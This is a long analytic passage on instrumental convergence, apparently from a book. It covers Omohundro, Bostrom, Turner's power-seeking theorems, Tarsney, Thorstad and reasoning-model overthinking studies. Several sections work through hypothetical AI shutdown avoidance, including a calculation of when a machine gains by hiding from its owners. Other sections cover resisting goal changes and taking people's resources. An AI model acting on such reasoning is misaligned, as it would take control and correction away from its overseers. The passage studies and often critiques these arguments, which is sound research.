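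The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, examines the whole argument and finds that it fails. One reason is that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance, however tiny, of some terrible outcome. That may be strange, but the penny removes the risk, so the agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss.

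Bales also doubts that competition produces agents that nobody could exploit. Company boards face strong commercial pressure to decide well, yet many vote by majority, which can produce the driver's loop. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their three-person board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the loops rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. An AI that satisfied the axioms could still be exploited in the everyday sense, by a swindler who lied to it or a better-informed investor who profited at its expense.

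Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation. When an agent has a detailed picture of the world, calculating expected utility exactly becomes intractable. The effort of getting closer to an exact answer might be more useful elsewhere, such as in learning how financial markets work.

Another of his points is a particular problem for Omohundro's argument. If the driver wants to rewrite itself so that it stops going round in circles, it has to reverse one of its three preferences, and each choice produces a different agent. If it reverses the preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, it will settle in Berkeley. Reversing one of the other two would make it settle in Palo Alto or San Francisco instead. By its present preferences, each of these cities is worse than one of the others. For example, a new self that settles in Berkeley will pay to leave Palo Alto for good, although the present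 self prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley. The wish to save petrol is a reason to reverse one of the preferences, but it doesn't determine which one, so it doesn't determine what the improved system will want.

Bales thinks AI systems may come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, particularly in situations they meet often and where others might actually exploit them. He doesn't conclude that expected utility is useless as a model.

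### The pressure that remains

*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes two versions of Omohundro's claim. The weaker version is that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and the stronger is that it very likely would. The case study finds strong evidence for the weaker version in his paper. The objections to convergence mainly affect the stronger version, because they still allow for some pressure towards consistency, which varies in strength from system to system.

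Grace lists conditions a system must meet before this pressure would change it. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are spread through a large network. The likely loss must be big enough to be worth its attention. The system must also respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, rather than deciding that losing the money was fine because every trade was good. Finally, it must be able to alter its own preferences. AI Impacts leaves open whether the pressure is strong, and allows that it may often be too weak to matter. Developers could make the changes instead, but they would mostly be trying to make the system want what they want, and making it more consistent might do little to help.

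A system that can rewrite itself may decide not to. Omohundro warns that a slight change to a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, so he expects the system to deliberate carefully before modifying itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the premise that AI systems would want to improve themselves.

Even a system willing and able to rewrite itself needs a reason to look beyond its next action. If the driver considers only the coming trip, it will find each one worth $10 and never notice a problem. It will discover the waste only if it already cares how much money it will have left after many trips. Omohundro's argument can explain how a system with this concern might become more consistent, but not how a system would acquire the concern in the first place.

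## From almost any goal to survival, stable goals and resources

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain instrumental goals, such as survival, stable goals and resources, will probably be useful to any system that plans ahead and has a final goal extending some way into the future. The thesis also holds that such a system is likely to pursue them. Their usefulness follows from expected utility under a few conditions, but the claim that agents will pursue them needs further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

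### Survival

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if its goal succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that its expected utility equals the probability of success. The machine estimates this probability at 0.9 if it keeps running. If its owners shut it down, the estimate falls to 0.2 rather than 0, because someone else may still finish the job. The machine also estimates a 50% chance of a shutdown. Its expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 if it does nothing to prevent a shutdown, and 0.9 if it makes certain that it keeps running.

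Avoiding shutdown therefore gains 0.35. The machine should do it only if it costs less than that, where the cost is whatever the effort takes away from its chance of success. Suppose hiding from its owners would use up so much time that its chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Hiding would then cost 0.4, and the machine would do better to carry on working and accept the risk. In general:

gain = s × (p_on − p_off)

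Here *s* is the probability of shutdown, p_on is the probability that the goal succeeds if the machine keeps running, and p_off is the probability that it succeeds if the machine is off. If *s* were only 1%, the gain would be 0.007, which hardly justifies any effort. If the owners had a replacement that would succeed with probability 0.9, the gain would be zero. With a replacement that would succeed with probability 0.95, the gain would be −0.025, and the machine would have a slight reason to prefer shutdown, because the calculation gives its survival no value of its own.

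### Keeping the same goals

The same calculation applies if the owners plan to change the machine's final goal and leave it running. The machine would then work for something else, and its present goal might again have only a 0.2 probability of success. Judged by that present goal, preventing the change is worth up to 0.35. Bostrom calls this tendency to protect final goals from change "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, since a machine will constantly adopt and drop instrumental goals as it learns more about what works.

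Bostrom suggests that for software, keeping its goals may be more basic than survival, the reverse of how people usually think of the two. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, but a copy with different goals is no substitute, however similar it is in other ways.

He also describes several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. If other agents can inspect its goals, they may refuse to make deals with it unless it values keeping promises for its own sake, so it may adopt that value to get the deals. Others may care what its goals are and reward or punish it accordingly. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory but apply only to situations that almost never arise, so deleting that part could be worthwhile. In each case the change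 serves the agent's present goals, so these exceptions fit the argument quite well. But they do mean that nobody can predict whether an agent will preserve its goals without knowing something about its circumstances.

The philosopher Rhys Southan and colleagues have a more basic objection. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment when it has the goal and fails to take the means, and it seems to have done nothing irrational.

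This objection may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that maximises expected utility would protect its goal even if changing it were not irrational. Before any change, the machine uses its current utility function to compare allowing the change with preventing it, and preventing it scores higher. The objection matters more for agents that choose in some other way, since the requirement to take suitable means to their goals would not by itself stop them from changing those goals.

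### Resources and the machine that wants 32 paperclips

Extra resources give the machine more options. Suppose its best plan with the computers it already has would succeed with probability 0.6, and a plan that needs a hundred more would succeed with probability 0.8. Getting the extra computers would raise its chance of success by up to 0.2. If they turned out to be useless, it could leave them switched off, so free resources never make such a machine worse off by its own standards.

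Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with mature technology and no rivals would be unlikely to stop acquiring resources, even if its goal were modest. If it cared only about its home planet, it could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the planet and computers that worked out better uses for it. Self-copying space probes would make this easier, because the machine would need to produce only one successful probe, and that probe's descendants would do the remaining work.

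Nick Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure that it has made exactly 32 and that they all meet the specification, so it can keep using more resources to check.

Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure, and each check (with any repairs) removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The next gains 0.0009, and the one after that 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent with nothing better to do keeps checking and keeps gathering resources for more checks. But if every check also lowered the agent's utility by 0.001, it would check once and stop. Bostrom states that his conclusion depends on checking having no relevant downside and on there being no better alternative. An agent with a small goal may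 therefore still keep seeking resources, though a small penalty for each check might prevent this.

He expects exceptions mainly because gathering resources can take more effort than it is worth. An agent may lack the technology to gather resources easily or turn them into anything useful. If others of similar power have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. He adds that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would change an agent's reasons.

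### The conditions the argument uses

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes instrumental goals with Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which means that something is necessary only if a given end is to come about. Fourie assumes that people impose this end on the system, and adds that the system must pursue it over a long period and in a particular environment. The arithmetic lets us list the conditions more exactly.

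- *A goal about future states.* Continued running must make a difference to whether the goal succeeds. Once Russell's coffee machine has delivered the coffee, p_on and p_off are equal, which was LeCun's point, unless the machine keeps checking the coffee as the other agent keeps checking its paperclips.
- *A model that includes the system itself.* The machine has to represent the fact that people can switch it off and predict what would follow. An ordinary chess program has no such model.
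- *Available means.* Some action within its power must make shutdown less likely.
- *No equally good successor.* If another machine would pursue the goal just as well, the gain disappears.
- *No outweighing goal.* The machine must not care more about something that resisting would damage, such as doing what its owners ask.
- *Low cost.* Resisting must take away less than it gains.

The arguments about goal preservation and resources need similar conditions. High intelligence is not one of the six conditions, but it makes some of them easier to meet, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to understand its situation and find a way to avoid shutdown that takes little effort. Designers can also try to prevent a condition from being met. It is harder to say how many goals and situations meet all six, and researchers have tried to find out with mathematical models.

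### A universe divided into regions

The earliest of these models, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), concerns resources. An agent acts in a universe divided into regions. At each step it distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there.

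They ask when the agent would leave such a region alone. They define a *cheap lunch* as a plan for a region that may need resources to get started but causes no lasting loss and produces something new. For example, solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If the resources from a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, and the plans don't compete for the same supplies, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region could make to the agent's utility.

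In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region with no weight. As long as the other regions contain enough 0s, the agent burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one. If their region has some weight, the agent turns its 0s into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who wanted a different pattern would not get it.

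Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not difficult. Much of the result comes from their definition of a "cheap lunch", which excludes any lasting loss of resources, so the practical question is whether taking resources from people would meet that definition. They think it would for a sufficiently powerful agent. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores on average about another 100 million joules. Space contains far more energy, but they argue that an agent could take both. Their agent trades with people only while trading brings in more than taking.

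The model is less informative about survival. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so it can die only if the modeller adds a special rule that stops its actions from having any effect. The agent also finds the best plan without effort, whereas a real system might have good reason to take a region's resources but never work out how to do it.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which actions are best for most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate, written γ, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones.

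Imagine a machine that must end up in one of four states and stay there. One state is being off, and the others, A, B and C, are different ways of staying on. Suppose the reward function makes off the best. Swapping the reward for off with the reward for any of the other states gives a new reward function for which off is no longer the best:

| Reward function | Off | A | B | C | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
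| Original | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | Off |
| Swap off and A | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Swap off and B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 1 | B |
| Swap off and C | 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 | C |

Suppose we draw the rewards for four states, one of which is off, independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, so off is best for one reward function in four. The machine would avoid shutdown in the other three-quarters of cases. With 99 ways of staying on, off would be best for only one reward function in a hundred.

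This result depends on the rewards being symmetric across states, though they don't have to be independent. Suppose we draw the reward for off uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the rewards for A, B and C uniformly from between 0 and 0.5. Half the time, the reward for off is above 0.5 and therefore the highest. The other half of the time, all four states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so off is best one time in four. Off is then best with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so most of these machines would choose shutdown.

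The count also depends on how finely the model divides the world. If the machine could be off in three ways, for example with different messages left on the screen, and the reward function could give each a different reward, the machine would choose to be off half the time.

Turner and colleagues generalise the swapping argument to much larger environments. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action when most of the versions made by swapping rewards between states favour it. They acknowledge that some versions may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers normally try to choose a good reward function. But they argue that it may still be hard to find a version that doesn't encourage harmful behaviour.

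Their definition of *power* also averages over reward functions. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* by following the best policy (rule for choosing actions), and R(s) is the reward for *s*. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. E means the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. A state that leads to a choice between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

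Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward over the very long run will avoid settling in any particular state if it has enough others to choose from. This applies to ordinary states as well as shutdown. A robot that can roam around a room will probably not stay in the exact centre forever, though it may well pass through. Shutdown is different only because the robot can't leave it, so the robot can avoid staying there only by never entering.

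The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on the machine caring about the long run. If it cares only about its next reward, and must choose between being off and a single state that leads on to A, B and C, it compares just two rewards. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the tendency vanishes. The driver who thinks only about the next trip is in much the same position.

The option that brings more power isn't always the best one, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Similarly, a traveller who prefers to arrive early might choose between a long road to three towns and a short road to only two of them. The long road keeps more possibilities open, but the short road is better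 whenever it leads to the traveller's favourite town, which it does two times out of three.

Power in this sense also doesn't have to mean power over anyone. The same theory suggests that a robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave fewer possibilities open. Turner and colleagues don't claim to know when power-seeking agents would take power from others.

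### From ideal agents to trained ones

No trained system finds the optimal policy in a complicated environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument applies to any *retargetable* way of making decisions, whether or not it is optimal. Retargetable means that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to a small set of outcomes can be turned into *n* settings that lead to a larger set, with no setting counted twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set.

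Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible endings in which the player is eaten by a ghost, gets a cherry or gets an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Being eaten has the highest utility in two of them, and a piece of fruit does in the other four. The theorem also covers a player who picks an ending at random, and so usually gets fruit, but not one who heads for the ghost whatever the utilities are. Neither player has a goal in any useful sense, so the pattern the theorem describes across settings may arise for reasons unrelated to planning.

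The result depends heavily on what the settings control. Suppose a player in another game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards depend on outcomes, most of them favour climbing down. If they depend on the moves themselves, climbing down is only one of five options, so most rewards favour a move that kills the player. Turner and Tadepalli point this out, and think systems with goals about outcomes would be both more useful and more worrying.

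Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early deep learning method, never gets out of the first room, whatever reward researchers give for the items in the player's inventory, so changing the reward can't redirect it to other rooms. A method that explores the whole level could learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword were worth more than the nearby key. On this view, present systems may be safe partly because they can't yet learn the complicated behaviour needed to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that this last step is speculation. It also assumes that different rewards in training would produce correspondingly different learned goals.

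In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to apply the argument to the goals that a system might learn. Thorstad (2026) sets out their reasoning in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* to criticise it. Training shows only how a system behaves in the states it visits, and many different reward functions would produce that same behaviour. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any of them.

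They then put the system in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. Suppose a learned reward function makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the system can keep returning to gives another reward function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will not choose shutdown. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of such states grows.

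Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson about stealing an albino snake. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system that had learned to comply with reasonable requests would probably treat a request to shut down as a reasonable one.

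This is a strong objection to the argument's numbers. It doesn't show that training will lead to the right generalisation, since a system could also learn from its tasks to overcome obstacles. Thorstad accepts that there may be a problem if training includes little experience of shutdown requests, but he argues that Krakovna and Kramár's theorem provides no evidence about how likely that problem is.

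### What random goals do and do not predict

All these counts treat a system's goals as if they were drawn at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how an agent with random desires would behave, and found weaker effects than Bostrom's thesis suggests. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises his conclusions. Random desires make some choices more likely without guaranteeing them, including choices that preserve the agent's desires and choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards self-preservation, and concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival. He also argues that the strength of the biases depends on how the distribution of desires is specified.

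A bias towards having more choices doesn't lead to a bias towards survival, even though a machine that is off has no choices. This may be because desires picked completely at random needn't involve the agent. If an agent wants some distant planet to have a certain number of moons, it has no general reason to think that its own survival would help.

Clark replies that the argument for survival doesn't need a statistical bias. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some length of time, shutting it down early lowers the chance of success, whatever the distribution of goals. That is true, and it is why p_on was higher than p_off for the machine at the start. But it covers only goals for which the agent's own work matters. The goals people give to machines will usually meet this condition, because people have little reason to build a machine whose operation makes no difference to its task.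 Clark also concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict behaviour without its size.

Gallow also objects that if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, the claim that power is useful is too trivial to be interesting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds with a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's ends. He represents a situation by the set of lotteries an agent could bring about from it, and counts one situation as more powerful than another if its set is larger.

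Tarsney then considers an expected utility maximiser about whose goals we know almost nothing, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, this agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney grants that the proofs are fairly elementary, but they also imply that an agent may accept some sacrifice or danger to reach the more powerful situation.

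Survival is one application. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving gives it every lottery that destruction would, and usually others. As Tarsney says, this is an idealisation. A machine that stays on and does nothing still uses electricity, and its owners may react differently to a machine they have failed to switch off.

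Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could reliably predict which one such an agent would choose. A four-outcome version of his example shows why. Suppose an agent can have either a veto, which rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, or a boost, which raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

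An agent that is easy to please gives three of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0. The veto lets it rule out the bad outcome and guarantee a utility of 1, while the boost gives it an expected utility of only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. So the easily pleased agent chooses the veto and the other chooses the boost, and predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

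The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which many powerful parties compete, seeking power is risky, and those who seek it give up things they may want, such as a quiet life. In that world, he thinks, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do. On his argument, the prediction depends on how capable the system is compared with everyone else, which the counting theorems leave out.

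He also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power would want others to have less. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody loses by it. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Machines with more than one goal

The machine in the opening calculation had one goal. Thorstad objects that real systems may have many, and that what helps with one goal may not help with all of them together. Staying on may help a system finish a report, but if it also has the goal of respecting people's wishes, it has a reason to stop when they ask. Predicting what it will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them against each other, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't provide that information.

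A request to shut down may also change what the machine believes. Suppose its goal is to help its owners, and it takes their request as a sign that it is about to do damage. Its estimated chance of success if it keeps running might then fall from 0.9 to 0.1, while its estimate if it stops remains at 0.2. It would now expect shutting down to serve its goal better. A machine that only wanted paperclips wouldn't have this reason to stop, since its owners' alarm wouldn't be evidence that it was making too few.

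Thorstad also objects to using the thesis in arguments that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Those arguments depend on systems resisting shutdown even when staying on would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would severely set back many final goals, so a system that usually had reason to stay on might have reason to shut down in these cases. One could avoid this conclusion by assuming that the system gives no weight to human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the catastrophe, but Thorstad calls these strong premises that don't follow from the thesis.

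The philosopher Nate Sharadin is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have proposed don't support its alarming conclusions. For a machine that maximises expected utility, the calculation at the start at least gives a definite answer, which is that an action promotes the goal if it raises the probability of success. Sharadin's objection matters more for systems that have goals in a looser sense.

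Thorstad is right that usefulness for one goal doesn't determine what a system with many goals will do. But his reply also assumes something about goals, because a system will defer to people's wishes only if it gives those wishes enough weight. The machine from the opening calculation would let its owners switch it off if it also lost 0.4 of utility by defying them, but it would still resist if it lost only 0.3.

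## Efficiency as a goal of an optimising system

A machine that maximises expected utility can do better by getting more resources or by making better use of those it has. Omohundro calls the tendency to use existing resources better the *efficiency drive*. In his 2007 talk, he described rational self-improving systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility.

Some of his examples of the drive are ordinary software engineering. A system could improve its algorithms, compress its data better, or keep data compressed in main memory and unpack it only in the small, fast cache. He thought human programmers would find the last of these too complicated to bother with. He also expected pressure on systems to build themselves from atomically precise parts, and to replace physical things with virtual ones, a trend he said he didn't like.

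### Dividing resources among parts

Omohundro's *resource balance principle* describes how an efficient system divides its resources. He imagines designing a human body with limited room for the heart and lungs. If giving the heart a little more room would add more to expected utility than giving the lungs the same amount, the designer should shift some room from the lungs to the heart. At the best division, a little more room would add the same expected utility in either organ.

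Suppose the chess robot has 100 units of computing power to divide between searching for moves and evaluating positions. Giving *x* units to search is worth 6√x, and giving *y* units to evaluation is worth 8√y. An even split is worth 6√50 + 8√50, or about 99. At that point another unit would add about 0.42 in search and 0.57 in evaluation, so the robot should move units to evaluation. The best division is 36 for search and 64 for evaluation, which is worth 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100. The marginal gains are then equal:

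3/√36 = 4/√64 = 0.5

The principle makes the marginal gains equal, not the shares, and it identifies the best division only when returns diminish. If the two parts were worth x² and y², an even split of 100 units would also have equal marginal gains, but it would be the worst division possible, worth 5,000 compared with 10,000 for putting everything into one part.

Finding the best division also takes resources. If the robot used 2 of its 100 units on the calculation, the best it could do with the other 98 would be 10√98, or about 99. This is exactly what it would have got from an even split with no calculation. A robot that divides its resources only once should therefore do the calculation only if it takes fewer than 2 units. If it will use the same division a thousand times, the calculation can be worth doing even if it takes many more units.

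### Why efficiency needs a horizon

Omohundro similarly expects systems to look for improvements of any kind early, because a system uses resources once to find and install an improvement, then benefits for the rest of its existence. But the system must have enough time left for the benefits to make up for the resources it used.

Suppose a machine produces one unit of output per step. It can stop for 10 steps to install an improvement that raises its later output by 25%. If it has *T* steps in all, it will produce *T* units without the improvement and 1.25 × (T − 10) with it. The improvement pays only if

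1.25 × (T − 10) > T, which means T > 50.

If the machine installed the improvement at the start, it would produce 37.5 units in 40 steps, compared with 40 units without the improvement. In 100 steps it would produce 112.5 units instead of 100. If it worked normally for the first 40 of those 100 steps and then stopped to install the improvement, it would produce only 102.5.

Even unlimited time doesn't make the improvement worthwhile for a machine that values later output much less. If it values each step's output at 97% of the previous step's, the improvement loses more than it gains, because 1.25 × 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.92, which is less than 1. Bostrom similarly lists a high discount rate among the reasons an agent might not develop a technology.

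### Whose costs count

Bostrom calls the corresponding instrumental goal *technological perfection*, which at its simplest means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. An agent has to weigh the benefits of a new technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has.

The result also depends on whose values we apply. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom points out that the Luddite weavers, who expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, may have had good reason to oppose them. He concludes that technological perfection is a widely shared instrumental goal only if we judge costs and benefits by the final goals of a particular agent in a particular social setting.

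Even a *singleton*, his term for an agent with no serious rivals that can set global policy alone, might leave some technologies undeveloped because it has no use for them or because its final goal rules them out. A world government unsure it would remain stable might avoid a technology that would make rebellion easier, even if the technology also had good uses. A singleton would also lack some of the reasons people now have for developing technology, such as arms races.

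### A goal, a means and a trained habit

Efficiency can be a final goal, as it was for the robot that would let itself be unplugged, or an instrumental one, as it is for the chess robot. It can also be a property of a system's computations that engineers or a training process selected for. A pocket calculator, for example, has no goals, but it uses very little power because engineers designed it that way.

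Omohundro's argument supports efficiency only as an instrumental goal. It assumes some other goal and shows that waste hinders achieving it, so it gives no reason to save anything when saving wouldn't help achieve that goal. It also doesn't explain the calculator, whose designers did all the reasoning about cost.

Changing the price of a resource would help to tell these cases apart. If electricity became free and unlimited, a system that saved it only as a means to another goal would have no reason to continue, while a system with saving as its final goal would carry on. A system that saved it out of trained habit would probably also carry on, at least until someone retrained it.

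A more efficient system won't necessarily use fewer resources. Suppose each unit of computing power the robot uses reduces its utility by 0.5. If evaluation with y units adds 8√y of utility, the robot uses 64 units, because beyond that another unit adds less than 0.5. If a better algorithm makes evaluation 25% more productive, so that it adds 10√y, the robot uses 100 units, because each unit now adds more. If it needed only as much from evaluation as before, about 41 units would be enough. Whether greater efficiency lowers consumption therefore depends partly on whether the goal has a limit. Bostrom expects better technology to give a superintelligence with an open-ended goal stronger reasons to acquire resources, since it makes them both more useful and easier to obtain.

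### Reasoning models on easy questions

Some evidence on trained systems comes from *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate work before they answer. Each *token* they write, a word or piece of a word, takes computation that costs money.

In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. They had a language model write simple questions in 72 subjects and kept only those that another run of the model answered correctly eight times out of eight. One question was how long a 1-metre steel rod is in centimetres. Adding 133 easy mathematics problems brought the set to 1,460 questions. Among the reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B used the fewest reasoning tokens, averaging 154 per question. OpenAI's o3 averaged 235, Qwen3-8B 1,588, and Magistral Small more than 3,300.

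Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that this extra reasoning brings little or no benefit on easy questions. However, the models that can run with reasoning on or off did slightly better on these questions with it on. Qwen3-8B rose from 95.9% to 98.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 97.4% to 99.3%. Reasoning made a much larger difference on the hard problems, raising Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 47.7%.

Whether 1,588 tokens are a waste therefore depends on the goal they are judged against. A user who pays for them to convert metres to centimetres can fairly complain. But if developers reward a model for correct answers and don't penalise it for using tokens, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy justifies using any number of them. Bostrom's agent kept checking its 32 paperclips for the same reason, although a model can learn such a habit in training without ever calculating its value. *Mitigating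 Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that rewards of this kind may be the root cause of overthinking.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures waste by counting the steps a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer, in cases where the answer doesn't change. R1-VL, a model that works with images and text, wrote about 18 such steps on average. DualMind-VLM, trained to choose between fast and slow reasoning, wrote about 5. This measure probably overstates the waste, because the model isn't told when its answer is correct, and some of the extra steps may be sensible checks.

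### Putting a price on tokens

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, treat the number of tokens as a choice with a cost. The utility of spending *n* tokens on a question is

U(n) = P(correct | n) − λC(n)

Here P(correct | n) is the chance of a correct answer with *n* tokens, C(n) is the penalty for using them, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A model should continue until the gain from a few more tokens no longer exceeds the weighted penalty they add. Hard questions usually justify more tokens because the gains take longer to shrink.

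To train models towards this, they sampled 16 answers to each problem. If the model got more than 75% right, they reduced the reward for longer answers. If it got fewer than 25% right, they gave longer correct answers a bonus. The table gives the average number of tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with accuracy in brackets. The models are versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

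| Model | Before this training | Reward for correctness only | Plain length penalty | Reward adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,712 (38.3%) | 722 (90.9%) | 405 (91.3%) | 168 (90.5%) |
| 8B | 304 (81.6%) | 825 (92.5%) | 391 (92.5%) | 311 (92.5%) |
| 14B | 391 (85.8%) | 736 (94.0%) | 327 (93.7%) | 266 (94.0%) |

When the reward counted only correctness, the two larger models wrote about two to three times as much as before. The adjusted reward gave the same accuracy with over 60% fewer tokens, so most of the extra writing was unnecessary. The smallest model's answers instead became shorter, even without a penalty. Wu and colleagues suggest that it followed instructions poorly before this training and so repeated itself.

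A plain penalty slightly lowered accuracy on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 8B model scored 22.1% with 7,389 tokens when only correctness was rewarded. The plain penalty cut the length to 6,247 tokens but lowered the score to 20.8%, while the adjusted reward gave 22.9% with 7,275 tokens. *DLER* (2025) disputes that simple penalties must reduce accuracy, and attributes earlier losses to poor optimisation techniques. Its method gives no reward to any answer over a fixed length. With better optimisation, it cut the average length by over 70% and recovered the lost accuracy.

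Models can also apply what they learn from such training to new problems. *LAPO* (2025) reports that after length-adaptive training, the length of a model's reasoning rose almost in proportion to difficulty. On the hardest competition problems, the models wrote much longer solutions than any they had produced in training. They had evidently learned a general habit of matching effort to difficulty, not just to keep answers short, but training still selected that habit.

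### Shorter answers without a length penalty

In some experiments, answers became shorter although nobody had added a penalty for length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) traces this to PPO, a common training method that averages the loss over all the tokens in an answer. With some simplification, the average loss is proportional to −R/T, where *R* is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, and *T* is the number of tokens.

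If *R* is 1, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of −0.001 and an answer of 2,000 tokens has a loss of −0.0005. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the shorter answer. If *R* is −0.5, the losses are 0.0005 and 0.00025, and training favours the longer one. A model will therefore tend to become wordier if it is usually wrong during training and more concise if it is often right.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and its answers grew longer as the loss fell. They then trained two models on eight problems, with no length penalty. Average length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger, while average accuracy rose slightly. These results look a little better than they are. The researchers chose versions of the models partly for their short answers, and average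 accuracy rose only because a large improvement on science questions outweighed slight declines on the three mathematics benchmarks.

Rewarding outcomes alone can also make answers too short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained this way ended up writing almost nothing, and its answers contained too little reasoning.

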